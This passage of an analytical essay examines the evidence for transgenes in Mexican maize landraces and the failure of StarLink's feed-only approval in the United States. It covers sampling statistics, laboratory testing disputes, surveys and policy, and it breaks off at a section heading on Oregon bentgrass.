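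The evidence for 2001 is stronger than the evidence for 2004. Two laboratories agreed on the 2001 plants, and a different method supported their finding. The 2004 positives rest on repeated PCR in one laboratory, with no blot or sequencing reported, and the team acknowledged that single PCR tests occasionally gave false positives. Only the 2004 leaf results conflict with the seed survey, because transgenes could have been in the villages in 2001 and gone by 2003.

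### What clustering does to the odds

Even with the right unit, (1 − q)^n assumes that the transgene is equally common everywhere. That is unlikely if it arrives when one farmer sows a handful of grain bought from a shop, because some fields would then have quite a lot of it and most would have none.

An extreme case shows how much this matters. In 2003 Ortiz-García and colleagues took an average of 1,166 seeds from each of 43 fields. If 1% of the seeds were transgenic in one field out of every hundred and the other 99 fields had none, the average would still be one in 10,000, and the formula would still give a 0.00665 chance of finding no transgenic seeds. But a sample that size from an affected field would almost certainly contain one, so the survey would find none only if all 43 fields were unaffected. The chance of that is 0.99^43, or 65%, and taking ten times as many seeds from the same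 fields would hardly change it.

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues simulated 1,000 villages of 81 fields each to estimate how much transgenes would cluster. Each year, every farmer had a 1% chance of planting transgenic seed, and those who planted it gave it up the next season. Pollen moved only between neighbouring fields that flowered at the same time, at a rate of 1.5%. Farmers occasionally replaced some or all of their seed with another farmer's. After seven simulated years, the transgene's frequency was near zero in most fields and above 2% in a few.

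They then sampled these villages the way each real survey had, with the transgene making up an average of 0.02% of the gene copies. If the transgene were spread evenly, a survey like that of 2003 would have a probability of about 1.00 of detecting it. With clustering, the probability falls to 0.82 if pollen mixes freely and to 0.65 if it doesn't.

For a survey like that of 2004, which covered more fields, the probability of detection falls only to 0.94 or 0.92. At the assumed average frequency, clustering therefore makes the empty 2003 survey unsurprising, but an empty survey in 2004, the year in which the two teams disagree, would still be surprising. The simulation explains less of the dispute than one would think from the 2003 figures alone. However, the average frequency is a guess, and a rarer transgene would be easier to miss.

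### Two villages, five fields each

Both teams visited Jaltianguis and Xiacui in 2004. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues had positives in 8 of 30 fields in the first village and 3 of 30 in the second. Ortiz-García and colleagues sampled five fields in each. If those rates were right, the chance that five random fields would all be clean is

Jaltianguis: (22/30)^5 = 0.21

Xiacui: (27/30)^5 = 0.59

Both villages: 0.21 × 0.59 = 0.13

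Finding no transgenes in either village would therefore be ordinary bad luck, with a chance of about one in eight. Ortiz-García and colleagues had also sampled two fields in Jaltianguis and one in Xiacui in 2003. If the rates were the same that year, the chance of finding none in any of the thirteen visits would be about 6%.

The calculation assumes that Ortiz-García and colleagues chose their fields at random with respect to the transgene, though the choice depended partly on which farmers wanted to take part. It treats the two villages as independent and allows the same field to be drawn more than once. Requiring five different fields from the 50 lowers the joint probability slightly, to 0.11. The calculation also assumes that all eleven positive fields were real positives and that anyone who sampled one would have detected the transgene, and this last assumption is much too generous.

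In nine of the eleven positive fields, only one of the six batches of 50 leaves was positive, which suggests about one transgenic plant among the 300 sampled. Ortiz-García and colleagues took about ten cobs from a field. If they would have detected the transgene in only half of the positive fields they sampled, the joint chance of missing it rises from 0.13 to 0.38.

The choice of unit matters even more here. Across the two villages, 14 of the 360 leaf batches were positive. If each positive batch held one transgenic leaf, about one plant in 1,300 carried the transgene. Ortiz-García and colleagues tested 12,020 seeds from cobs in these villages in 2004. If seeds carried the transgene as often as plants did, and each seed was an independent draw, their chance of missing it was about one in 11,000, and the two surveys would contradict each other. By the effective-size formula, though, those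 seeds are equivalent to only 368 independent ones, and the chance of missing the transgene was about three in four.

The truth probably lies between these figures, since a cob pollinated by many plants should count for more than four seeds in a search for stray pollen. But the surveys contradict each other only if one treats the seeds on a cob as nearly unrelated. Snow, a co-author of the 2005 survey, accepted that patchiness could explain why it had found nothing, and wrote that anyone quoting an upper limit should attach strong caveats about its assumptions.

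In *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico*, Dyer, Serratos-Hernández and colleagues (2009) avoided part of the problem by testing only whether each seed lot (a farmer's stock of one kind of seed) contained a transgenic protein. They thought estimates of a gene's frequency beyond a single plot would be misleading unless researchers first worked out how the local maize populations were structured.

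### What the laboratory counted as positive

Chapela gave a different explanation in 2005, telling Marris that the commercial laboratories used conservative thresholds for declaring a match. Bernd Schoel, Genetic ID's director of research and a co-author of the survey, replied that the screen was as sensitive as possible given the sample size.

PCR results appear as bands on a gel, and someone has to decide whether a faint band counts as a positive. Genetic ID compares each band with those from mixtures with known transgenic content, such as 0.1% and 0.01%, and checks that duplicate tests agree. It had set its criteria for ground seed, in which one transgenic kernel among thousands should give a weak signal.

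Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues sent Genetic ID leaf tissue from ten of their positive plants and ten negative ones. All ten positives showed clear bands and the negatives showed none, but the company first reported nine of the positives as "not detected". It thought the bands were too weak for leaves from single transgenic plants, which should contain the gene in every cell. After the team explained that the samples came from individual plants, the company scored later results of this kind as "detected", but gave no percentage. Anyone who read only the first reports, without the gel photographs, would have concluded that almost all the plants were free of transgenes.

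The team also sent blind positives, samples that they knew to be transgenic but did not identify to the company.

| Blind sample | Genetic ID's result for 35S |
|---|---|
| Leaf, MON810 (Monsanto) | Found |
| Leaf, NK603 (Monsanto) | Missed |
| Leaf, a non-commercial line with the *cry1Ab* gene | Missed |
| MON810 seed, 1 in 50 | Found |
| MON810 seed, 1 in 100 | Found |
| MON810 seed, 1 in 1,000 | Found |

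The two misses don't overturn the 2005 result, because Ortiz-García and colleagues sent seed, not leaves, and Genetic ID found the transgene in all three seed mixtures. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues said they had no reason to suspect false negatives in the seed tests. GeneScan had also tested seed from every village in 2004 and found nothing. The 2005 team counted a gel as negative only if they saw no band, not even a faint one, so the problem with the leaf reports shouldn't have arisen.

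Three successes are still weak evidence for the 2005 paper's sensitivity figure of "close to 100%". A laboratory that detected only 37% of such samples would get all three right about one time in twenty. The weakest blind mixture was one transgenic seed in 1,000, whereas many of the survey's 2004 batches held several thousand seeds. The blind seed also came from a commercial variety, and landrace DNA may behave differently in the test. Cleveland and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody had independently checked the laboratories' accuracy.

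Finding no transgenic seeds is weaker evidence of their absence if the laboratory misses some positives. If it detects a share s of the transgenic seeds it receives, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − sq)^n. When s is one half, that chance rises from 0.00665 to 0.08 for 2003. This weakens the result, but much less than changing the unit from seeds to plants does.

### The testing company's objection

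In October 2009 Schoel and John Fagan, Genetic ID's founder, published the comment *Insufficient evidence for the discovery of transgenes in Mexican landraces*. They argued that the faint bands came from laboratory contamination. They also denied that the NK603 leaf, one of the blind positives their company had missed, contained NK603. Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2009) quoted and answered both charges in *Resolution of the Mexican transgene detection controversy*. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Schoel was defending his company and a survey he had co-authored, and the other team was defending its own laboratory work.

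One test result supported the contamination charge. Genetic ID ran a quantitative test on one of the nine disputed plants and measured 0.60% transgenic material. A plant with one copy of the gene should give a reading near 50%, so a reading below 1% does look like a stray trace. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues replied that band strength at the end of a PCR run is a poor guide to quantity, and that landrace DNA can amplify badly. Their reply explains faint bands better than it explains such a low quantitative reading.

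The team's other evidence is stronger. The plant that measured 0.60% was also positive on the Southern blot, which should not detect trace amounts. The team sequenced the 35S fragments from nine of the plants and found three slightly different versions, which a single contaminant would be unlikely to produce. The two laboratories, working independently, also found their positives in the same families of seed. The team estimated the probability that contamination would produce such a match at less than 0.001.

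The team also tested for the insect-killing protein itself, and the results were less clear. Of 347 seedlings from the 2001 collection, 33 were positive, and 20 of these belonged to the ten families that had already tested positive for 35S. But only six of the 33 came from the three localities where the team had confirmed transgenes by PCR. It is unclear from the reply whether the protein test gave false positives or the strict PCR rule excluded localities that did have transgenes.

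Together, the blot, the sequences and the agreement between laboratories make contamination a poor explanation for the 2001 positives. Contamination is much harder to rule out for the 2004 leaves, which had none of these checks.

Readers could not settle the dispute over NK603 from the published exchange. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues said they had grown the plant from certified seed and confirmed the gene themselves. Schoel and Fagan argued from their own test that the gene was absent. Genetic ID treated details of its method as proprietary, so outsiders could not check why the test might have failed, and they had to take the customer's word for what was in the sample. A third party could have prevented the argument by preparing the blind samples, keeping a sealed duplicate of each and recording the contents before anyone ran a test.

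The two sides also had no agreed test for detecting transgenes in landraces. In *Challenges for transgene detection in landraces and wild relatives*, Agapito-Tenfen and Wickson still found none in 2017.

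## Later surveys across Mexico and the policy response

Sampling a few mountain villages could not show how far transgenes had spread in Mexico, so later teams sampled many more places. In September 2025, the journalist Manjarrez reported in *Scientists Divided on Mexico's Genetically Modified Corn Ban* that scientists no longer debated whether the landraces contained transgenes but still disagreed about whether their presence mattered.

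### What settled the question of presence

*Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico* used a household survey designed to represent the whole rural population. The team collected three good ears of each kind of maize the households had kept from the 2002 harvest, grew seedlings and tested up to 60 per seed lot for two engineered proteins. Ten of 321 lots (3.1%) contained a protein that kills insects, and six of 327 (1.8%) contained one that protects the plant from the herbicide glyphosate. These positives are stronger evidence against the old contamination objection than another PCR study would be, because a stray fragment of 35S DNA cannot produce a protein. However, sensitivity was low. With 60 seedlings, the team could reliably detect a transgene only if more than 4.5% of a lot's seeds carried it.

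Later surveys tested maize for transgenic DNA. Rendón-Aguilar, Bernal-Ramírez and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal dynamics of detected transgenes in maize landraces*, tested 1,412 samples from Oaxaca and found transgenes in 24 of them. *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* reports positive samples from Mexico City, Oaxaca and Chiapas. The largest survey, published in 2023, covered 3,204 samples from 15 states and found transgenes in every state. June Simpson, a plant geneticist at the research institute Cinvestav, started it to study landrace diversity. She told Manjarrez that adding transgene markers was simple once her team had the samples.

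Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues got less clear results. They sent portions of 53 samples to three laboratories, which often disagreed despite following the same protocols. Nineteen samples gave a signal in at least one laboratory. Each laboratory that found a signal then repeated the test ten times, and the team called a sample "likely positive" if at least five repeats gave a signal. Only six samples passed. One was a known landrace, from a market stall, and the other five were white maize of unknown type. This is thin support for the paper's conclusion that transgenes are very likely to be present in landraces, but the wider case doesn't depend on it. For contamination to explain all the findings, it would have had to cause false positives for several teams, in different laboratories and with two kinds of test.

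In 2024, the Mexican government reported a much higher figure, with transgenes in 25% of samples from 856 storage sites for grain, seed and flour. But engineered grain can enter Mexico legally, so finding transgenes in stored flour is not evidence of what is growing in the fields.

### Why the percentages are not a trend

| Survey | Where and when | One observation | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
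| *Dispersal of Transgenes* | 14 states, 2002 harvest | A seed lot: up to 60 seedlings, protein test | 3.1% and 1.8%, for two proteins |
| Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues | Oaxaca, 2008–2018 | A farmer's sample: usually 1,000 seeds or more, PCR | 1.7% |
| Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues | Two Oaxacan communities and nearby shops, 2015 | About 500 g of maize, PCR in three laboratories | 11% (6 of 53) |
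| *Local and Regional Dynamics* | Three states, 2017–2018 | A seed lot: ten ears or 500 g, PCR | 2% Mexico City, 7% Oaxaca, 13% Chiapas |
| Simpson's survey | 15 states, published 2023 | A catalogued maize sample, DNA markers | 4% to 52.9%, depending on the state |
| Mexican government | 856 storage sites, reported 2024 | A sample of grain, seed or flour | 25% |

The surveys differed in how likely they were to detect the same level of contamination, so the tenfold difference between the first and last rows does not show that contamination grew tenfold in twenty years. If one seed in 500 in a farmer's stock is transgenic, a sample of 60 seeds has an 11% chance of testing positive and a sample of 1,000 has an 86% chance, assuming the seeds are independent and the laboratory misses nothing. The 2002 figure would therefore be lower even if contamination in the fields had not changed.

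The yearly figures from Oaxaca seem to show the opposite trend. Rendón-Aguilar's team found positives in 7.6% of samples in 2008, 0.9% in 2010 and 1.0% in 2018. But the 2008 samples came from the southern mountains and the coast, while the 2018 samples came from the northern mountains, and the laboratory method had also changed. *Local and Regional Dynamics* reports a rate for the northern mountains above Oaxaca's 7% average at almost the same time. The two teams visited different farmers, and neither survey explains the difference between their results.

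Even resampling the same villages showed no clear trend. Jaltianguis and Xiacui, the villages at the centre of the dispute over the 2004 samples, had no positives in 2018, while two villages that had previously tested negative had some. Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues concluded that transgenes disappear from a village and return with outside seed. They may be right, but most of the positives were too weak to quantify, and the team usually sampled only 10 to 30 farmers in a village, so it could easily have missed a transgene that had been there all along.

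### Grain that becomes seed

In 2015, a farmer in a Zapotec community near the city of Oaxaca ran out of maize and bought some from Diconsa, the state-run chain of food shops. The farmer then sold seed to two others. Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues found transgenes in all three farmers' maize and in a sample from the local Diconsa shop. Diconsa had apparently stopped buying imported maize by 2004, so either it had started again or the Mexican grain it sold was no longer free of transgenes.

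The second community in the study, a remote Mixe village, owns its land in common, and its assembly has banned farmers from replacing traditional seed with hybrids or maize from elsewhere. All 20 of its samples tested negative. The rule is easy to enforce without a laboratory because it covers all outside maize. Most farmers in both communities knew little or nothing about engineered maize. Still, this is evidence from only one village, and its isolation would have protected it anyway. Three of the 20 farmers also said they sometimes added seed from outside the community.

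Shop grain seldom lasts long as seed. *Dispersal of Transgenes* gives the growth of a type of seed from one season to the next as

λ = p + qC

where p is the share of seed lots that farmers save, q is the share they pass on, and C is the number of farmers who receive each of those. The type spreads if λ is above 1. Farmers saved only 37% of the lots that had started as grain and passed on 13%, so each lot they shared would have had to reach nearly five farmers just to keep the type from declining. For seed that came from other farmers, the shares were 79% and 22%, and one recipient was enough. But grain can cross with a landrace before the farmer gives up on it, and farmers then save and share its genes along with the landrace. Of the positive lots with a known origin, farmers had owned 55% since before 1996, when large-scale planting of engineered maize began in the United States. The transgenes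 must have entered those lots later.

Imported grain does not explain the whole pattern. The positives were concentrated in the southeast, where about 13% of lots had one of the proteins. Yet none of the 266 lots there whose origins the team recorded came directly from Diconsa or from abroad. The team suggested that small seed companies or a government seed programme might have spread transgenes in the 1990s. The glyphosate-resistance protein is especially puzzling because its most likely source went on sale in the United States only in 2001, a year before the harvest. The team suggested that this maize might have escaped before it went on sale. A DNA test of those six lots would have helped rule out a false positive.

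The amount of outside seed is also a poor predictor of how common transgenes are. In *Local and Regional Dynamics*, farmers in Mexico City brought in 15.6% of their seed from outside their locality and their maize had the fewest transgenes, while farmers in Chiapas brought in 2.2% and theirs had the most. The paper suggests smuggling from Guatemala and the wide use of hybrid seed as explanations for Chiapas, but it doesn't test either.

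Authorised field trials did not reliably predict where transgenes would appear either. Mexico allowed limited planting of engineered maize, mostly in northern states, in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Simpson's team found no direct link between the number of permits in a state and the frequency of transgenes there, and found transgenes in central states that had never had a permit. Transgenes were more common in the north overall, and Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues found hybrid seed in Oaxaca that came from Sinaloa, a state with trials, so the trials may have contributed. But the permits controlled only a few known fields and did not cover grain sold in shops.

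### The dispute over harm

Simpson told Manjarrez that her results showed no sign of transgenic maize replacing the landraces. Luis Herrera-Estrella, a plant biotechnologist who opposes the ban, expects that it never will. He pointed out that conventional hybrids have crossed with landraces for decades and the landraces still exist. He thinks the real threats are that people are leaving the countryside and that landraces are expensive to grow and yield little.

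*Local and Regional Dynamics* gives a more negative account of the same history. The number of native varieties has fallen over recent decades, and the paper lists hybrids among the causes. So the comparison with hybrids is a good reason to doubt that transgenes will wipe out the landraces, but it is weak evidence that crossing does no damage.

Ana Wegier, a conservation geneticist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, worries that the many transgenes designed to act on insects could also affect species other than their targets. Other scientists have suggested that insect resistance could pass to weeds. Carlos Blanco, an entomologist at the University of New Mexico, accepts that transgenes can affect beneficial animals but compares this with the effects of the insecticides that farmers would otherwise spray. He credits engineered cotton with nearly eliminating one major pest, the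 tobacco budworm, and reducing the environmental damage from insecticides.

*Dispersal of Transgenes* gives reasons to doubt that transgenes helped landraces enough to spread by themselves in 2002: the main target of the insect toxins, the European corn borer, is not a pest in Mexico, and subsistence farmers rarely used glyphosate. Transgenes could become more useful if farming practices change. Every farmer surveyed in Chiapas in 2017 and 2018 used herbicides, and where glyphosate is one of them, a resistant plant would have an advantage.

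The evidence so far counts against a rapid loss of diversity, but it is much weaker against a slow one, because the transgene surveys mostly recorded whether a gene was present and did not follow the same landraces over time. The mechanisms that concern Wegier are plausible, but nobody has yet measured such damage to Mexico's maize. Sarah Agapito-Tenfen, who supports the ban, complained to Manjarrez that there is no funding for research into the risks.

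### From moratorium to constitution

The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, whose draft report had leaked, published the final version in 2004. It recommended that Mexico enforce its moratorium by minimising imports of live engineered grain, and mentioned milling at the point of entry as one way to do this. A milled kernel cannot sprout, so milling would have directly addressed spread through shop-bought grain. Mexican policy concentrated on planting instead. The government lifted the moratorium later in the 2000s, and its draft laws were based on the assumption that restricting commercial planting to areas of industrial farming could prevent or reverse any spread. *Dispersal of Transgenes* warned in 2009 that this might not work, because grain and seed move between regions.

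In 2013 a coalition of opponents brought a class action, and legal challenges that year stopped planting again. A presidential decree in 2023 banned engineered maize for human consumption, which also restricted imports for that purpose. The United States brought a formal trade challenge, which Mexico lost in late 2024. That case was about limits on using engineered maize, so Mexico could still ban its cultivation. In March 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum enacted a constitutional reform that bans cultivation and requires an evaluation of all other uses. The ban also covers maize modified by newer methods such as CRISPR, which can edit a plant's own genes.

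An appeals court was due to rule on the class action in October 2026, according to SinEmbargo's *La demanda para proteger al maíz nativo de los transgénicos* (2026), but the judges asked the Supreme Court to take the case. On 9 October, SinEmbargo's *SCJN atrae juicio sobre maíz transgénico y semillas nativas* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to accept it, and that the plaintiffs said the suspension of planting was still in force. A day later, El Imparcial's *La Suprema Corte falló a favor del maíz mexicano* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had ruled in favour of native maize. The two reports conflict, but even El Imparcial described the decision as protection while the trial continues, which would not be a final judgment.

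### What a planting ban can promise

A planting ban restricts what people may do, but it doesn't describe where transgenes are. The Mexican reform is closer to a containment assurance because it states that maize cultivation in the country "must be free of genetic modifications" made by techniques that cross natural barriers. As a description of Mexico's fields, this was false from the start, since Simpson's team had already found transgenes in all 15 states it sampled. A farmer who has saved seed from a transgenic landrace for years unknowingly plants maize that doesn't meet this requirement every spring.

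The implied tolerance is zero, so the government would learn nothing new from another positive sample. To learn whether the ban was working, it would need to measure how common transgenes are and later repeat the measurement in the same way. *New Genes in Traditional Seed Systems* (van Heerwaarden, Ortega Del Vecchyo and colleagues, 2012) simulated a survey of three fields in each of 50 villages. In the model, one village grew engineered maize for 100 seasons and stopped, and the survey took place 50 seasons later. The survey would have had a 74% chance of detecting the transgene if it had been spread evenly, but only a 14% chance with seed exchange like that of real Mexican farmers. The farmers often replaced all their seed but rarely mixed old and new, so the gene remained patchy. With a 14% chance per survey, the government would need about 20 independent surveys to have a 95% chance of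 at least one detection, compared with three surveys at 74%.

The wider ban is also harder to monitor. The DNA surveys mostly looked for 35S and NOS, and a gene-edited plant may contain neither.

*Local and Regional Dynamics* recommends labeling imported grain and regularly testing both that grain and the hybrid seed sold for planting. Testing the seed makes sense because any positive would be a warning. Testing American grain would reveal little, since about 95% of US maize is engineered. Milling the grain instead would do more good. Mexico is also importing more maize. El Economista's *México aumenta importaciones de maíz tras disminución en superficie de cosecha* (2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that the country will produce 23.5 million tonnes of maize in 2026 and consume 48.2 million.

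Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues gave farmers certificates with the results of their transgene tests in 2011 and 2018 and advised them not to plant seed of unknown origin. Farmers responded by asking for more tests, but the team found it difficult to persuade them to destroy their own maize. They were attached to it, and one or two people in a village had bred some of it themselves.

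## StarLink maize: approved for animal feed only

In Mexico, grain sold as food ended up as seed. In the United States, grain sold as animal feed ended up as food.

### The promise

StarLink maize makes Cry9C, a protein from a soil bacterium that kills caterpillars such as the European corn borer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates insecticides, including those that plants make. In 1997 Plant Genetic Systems asked EPA to approve StarLink for all uses. But Cry9C withstood heat and survived four hours in simulated stomach fluid, traits that food allergens often share. Cry9C didn't otherwise resemble any known allergen, so EPA could not determine whether it was one. The company narrowed its request to animal feed, and in May 1998 EPA approved StarLink for feed and for industrial uses such as ethanol, but not for food, a decision regulators call a split approval.

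According to Uchtmann's legal case study *StarLink* (2002), EPA concluded that StarLink maize was safe for the public partly because it expected people to have almost no contact with Cry9C. If the maize got into food, the agency would lose part of its basis for calling it safe.

The terms for the 2000 crop covered the StarLink fields and any maize within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of them, because pollen would carry the gene into nearby plants. All of that grain had to go to animal feed or industrial use. The legal limit for Cry9C in food was zero. Aventis CropScience owned StarLink by then, and the terms made the company "liable for the actions of its customers". Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case* adds that EPA had required the original owner to get signed agreements from growers.

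This containment assurance was unusually complete, with a boundary, a tolerated level and an accountable company, but it lacked a way to detect a breach. EPA had decided that Cry9C needed no legal limit in feed, so it never asked the company for a test method that regulators could use on food.

### What growers were told

In October 2000 three Iowa State University professors and an assistant Iowa attorney general collected the paperwork behind StarLink seed. Harl, Ginder and colleagues, in *The StarLink Situation*, reproduce these documents:

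| Document | What it said about using the grain |
|---|---|
| Label text in the registration | No food use or export, for StarLink or anything within 660 feet |
| Tag on the seed bag | Nothing about food; it referred growers to a separate guide |
| Order form of at least one seed seller | Buyers could grow grain "for feeding or processing" |
| Grower agreement, April 2000 | Domestic feed or non-food industry only, buffer included |
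| Brochure, 2000 edition | The same limits, plus seed production |

A farmer could easily take "processing" to include a flour mill. *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) reports that Aventis said its seed bags carried the restrictions, but the tag that Harl and colleagues reproduce does not include them. The grower agreement was clear, but the company had not asked every grower to sign it. In October 2000, with the harvest under way, Aventis was still asking for missing signatures on its website. A grower who signed and then broke the agreement would lose the chance to plant StarLink in 2001.

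Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, did not believe most growers knew about the 660-foot buffer. John Wichtrich, who ran Aventis's commercial operations, said some growers had not known the grain was unfit for food, or had forgotten. Others had a small StarLink plot on a large farm and harvested everything together. Missouri's attorney general later sued Aventis, alleging that it had sold the seed there without telling farmers about the restrictions.

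In December 1999 a survey commissioned by the company found that two of 230 StarLink growers had sold their maize for food or export, and that another 12.6% did not know what had happened to it after the sale. The findings became public in September 2001, in a *New York Times* report cited by Taylor and Tick. Two growers in 230 is less than 1%, but the limit in food was zero, so the survey was enough to show, nine months before anyone tested a taco shell, that the assurance had failed. Farmers planted 40% more StarLink in 2000 than in 1999.

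### From the field to the mill

Even a grower who followed every rule could not control the whole buffer, because some of it lay on other people's land. The company's own report to regulators, *StarLink Corn Containment Program* (Gadsby, 2001), counts 2,079 neighbours with maize inside a buffer. They had not bought StarLink or agreed to anything. Harl and colleagues point out that such a neighbour could not reliably know whether StarLink pollen had reached the field, and would have sold the harvest as usual.

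The gene was also in seed not sold as StarLink. Garst, the main distributor, found a small amount of Cry9C in another hybrid it had produced in 1998, and by April 2001 at least 78 US seed companies had found some in their seed. A farmer who planted that seed would have had no reason to keep the harvest out of food.

The next step was the grain elevator, where a company buys grain from many farms, stores it together and ships it on. Taylor and Tick observe that the farmer is the only person in the chain who knows for certain which variety a load contains, but controls only the first sale. In late summer 2000, farmers emptied their stores of 1999 maize to make room for the new harvest, and elevator managers had no reason to suspect that some of it was StarLink.

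According to Gadsby's figures, growers sold 6.35 million bushels of the 2000 StarLink crop before the clean-up began, when nobody was supervising them (a bushel of maize weighs about 25 kilograms). About 60% went to elevators that supplied only feed and industrial users. Most of the rest, 2.5 million bushels, went to elevators that also handled other grain.

Contracts did not protect buyers either. Azteca Milling, whose Texas mill supplied the flour for the first taco shells to test positive, said it bought only from farmers contracted to grow varieties on its own list, none of them genetically engineered.

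### How 0.4% of the crop reached so many products

Farmers planted StarLink on about 250,000 acres (100,000 hectares) in 1999 and 350,000 acres in 2000, or 0.32% and 0.44% of the country's maize acreage according to Segarra and Rawson. If the 1999 harvest had mixed evenly with all other American maize, about one kernel in 300 would have been StarLink, and a sample of 2,400 kernels would have contained about eight.

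Real mixing is less even, but the arithmetic is similar. Gadsby considers a case in which a fifth of the 1999 StarLink harvest, 7.5 million bushels, entered ordinary trade and each bushel mixed with a hundred others. That would leave traces in 750 million bushels, or about 7% of all the maize in the system. By March 2001, elevators had found 437 million bushels containing some Cry9C, nearly twelve times the 1999 StarLink harvest. The company assumed this grain was from 1999, because it had most of the 2000 crop under control by then.

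The strip test that grain elevators used could detect one StarLink kernel in 400, while PCR could detect one in 100,000, which is less than one kernel per bushel. Because the legal limit was zero, any positive result made a food product unlawful.

EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein in Processed Human Foods* explains that wet milling, which produces syrup, starch and oil, removes nearly all the protein. Dry milling and the lime-cooking used for tortillas leave much more of it in the food, which is why the recalls mostly involved taco shells, tortillas, chips and cornmeal.

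### Discovery and recall

Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition that wanted engineered ingredients off the shelves until companies had tested and labelled them, discovered StarLink in human food. It had Genetic ID, the Iowa company that later screened maize from Oaxaca, test taco shells from a shop near Washington. *The Washington Post* reported the result on 18 September 2000. Some officials were sceptical, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no method of its own for checking it. Four days after the report, Kraft, which sold the shells, confirmed the finding and recalled them.

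These first tests found StarLink's DNA, and laboratories detected the protein in food only later. Other companies followed Kraft and eventually recalled more than 300 products. In October a Japanese consumer group found StarLink in snacks and animal feed in Japan, which had not approved it for any use. Aventis gave up its registration that month, so nobody could legally plant StarLink again. StarLink was not the only unapproved engineered crop to reach American food.

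### The claim to have found 99%

On 29 September 2000 Aventis and the US Department of Agriculture set up a programme to buy the grain or direct it to approved uses, and offered growers an extra 25 cents a bushel to take part. By April 2001 the company was saying it had located over 99% of the maize grown from StarLink seed. Uchtmann repeats the figure and calls the programme very successful.

The figure covers only the 2000 harvest from StarLink seed. It excludes neighbours' maize, contaminated hybrids and the 1999 crop, which had apparently caused most of the food recalls. Growers reported 49.1 million bushels, and Gadsby could not trace 0.03 million of them, so the company had located more than 99.9%. But the located grain included what had gone to mixed elevators, and Aventis was still checking what those elevators had done with it. Gadsby concluded that over 99% "has been contained on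 farm", but by the report's own numbers only 42.7 million bushels, or 87%, were still on farms when the programme began.

The total also depended on growers coming forward. The seed companies' customer lists had "numerous flaws", in Gadsby's words. The planted area should have yielded about 52.5 million bushels, 3.4 million more than growers reported. A poor harvest could explain the gap, and so could growers the company never found. The payments gave growers good reason to come forward, so the programme probably found most of the 2000 crop. It could not find most of the 1999 crop, because people and animals had eaten much of it before anyone looked.

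### What it cost

Early estimates of the buy-back ranged from $60 million to $100 million. Wichtrich later recalled that the company had expected to spend between $100 million and $1 billion and ended up paying several hundred million, which its insurance covered (WRAL TechWire, 2016). Two companies, one of them an Aventis subsidiary, also agreed to pay $110 million to maize farmers who said the affair had hurt them financially (Just Food). The court in that case found that the company had a duty to keep StarLink out of the food supply (farmdoc daily, 2015). Taco Bell's parent company paid its franchisees $60 million for lost sales, although their restaurants had never used the recalled shells.

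### Whether it made anyone ill

The FDA received reports of reactions from more than 40 people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considered 28 cases possibly related to StarLink, but blood tests linked none of them to Cry9C. Those tests covered only 17 people, which some observers thought too few, and some of EPA's scientific advisers questioned how well the test worked. Complainants also sent in 11 food samples, and 10 contained no StarLink.

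EPA's advisers judged in December 2000 that Cry9C had a "medium likelihood" of being an allergen, but that the amounts in food made a reaction unlikely. Aventis asked for a legal limit of 20 parts per billion. The advisers replied in July 2001 that they could not identify any safe level, and EPA left the limit at zero. EPA (2007) stated that no scientific evidence linked StarLink to allergic reactions. The blood tests are weak support for that conclusion because there were so few. The low exposure is better evidence, though it can't rule out a reaction in an unusually sensitive person.

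StarLink grain took years to leave the food supply, even though farmers had stopped planting it and the industry had tested hundreds of millions of bushels. EPA (2008) estimated that exposure to Cry9C had fallen from at most 57 micrograms per person per day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006, and concluded that testing grain for the protein no longer protected anyone.

### Bad practice or an impossible condition

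Stephen Johnson, EPA's deputy assistant administrator for pesticides, said in October 2000 that Aventis had been responsible for keeping StarLink in animal feed and that this responsibility "clearly was not met". The missing signatures and the vague order form support his claim, as do the rules that EPA imposed on other insect-resistant maize a year later. Those rules required companies to get a grower's signature before handing over any seed, let EPA see the agreements, and pay an independent party to survey growers on whether they were planting the required refuges of ordinary maize. Aventis could have taken similar steps to keep StarLink out of food.

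Others thought no company could have met the condition. Sano Shimoda, an agricultural biotechnology analyst, said at the time that it was almost impossible to track commodity grain through processing. Harl and colleagues concluded that regulators should not approve a variety for one use only "unless the system is prepared to carry out the necessary segregation". By 2016 Wichtrich largely agreed, saying that Aventis should never have accepted a split approval or relied on small seed companies to sell the product, and that something like this was bound to happen.

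The evidence supports both sides, because they are talking about different amounts of leakage. Better practice would have kept a lot of StarLink grain out of food. Company records indicate that in 1998, when farmers grew only about 10,000 acres of StarLink, they fed the whole harvest to cattle. But no grower agreement could have kept all of it out when the gene was already in other companies' seed and in neighbours' fields. Uchtmann argues that EPA should have refused the feed approval unless it could also justify a limit for stray traces in food. This seems right, since the agency had set a standard that the grain trade was very unlikely to meet. But to set such a limit, EPA would have had to answer the allergy question that had led it to split the approval.

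Environmental groups, food manufacturers and supporters of biotechnology called for an end to split approvals. Some wanted to keep them for special cases, such as plants that produce vaccines, if growers could keep these separate from food crops. On 7 March 2001 EPA announced that it would grant no more split approvals for engineered crops. Taylor and Tick questioned whether EPA had the legal power to refuse one, because neither relevant law expressly allowed it to reject a safe animal feed over doubts about keeping it out of food.

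Uchtmann expects the fear of huge damages to make companies enforce such limits, but Aventis was already liable for its customers' actions in 2000, and that did not get the agreements signed. The neighbours, elevator managers and millers were not its customers. They had made no promise about how StarLink would be used, and most did not know that one existed. A limit on use depends on people like them at every sale, whether the product is maize or an AI model with a use policy. EPA could hold Aventis responsible for what these people did, but an elevator manager still could not tell which truck was carrying StarLink.

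## Creeping bentgrass in Oregon: an escape that could not be reversed

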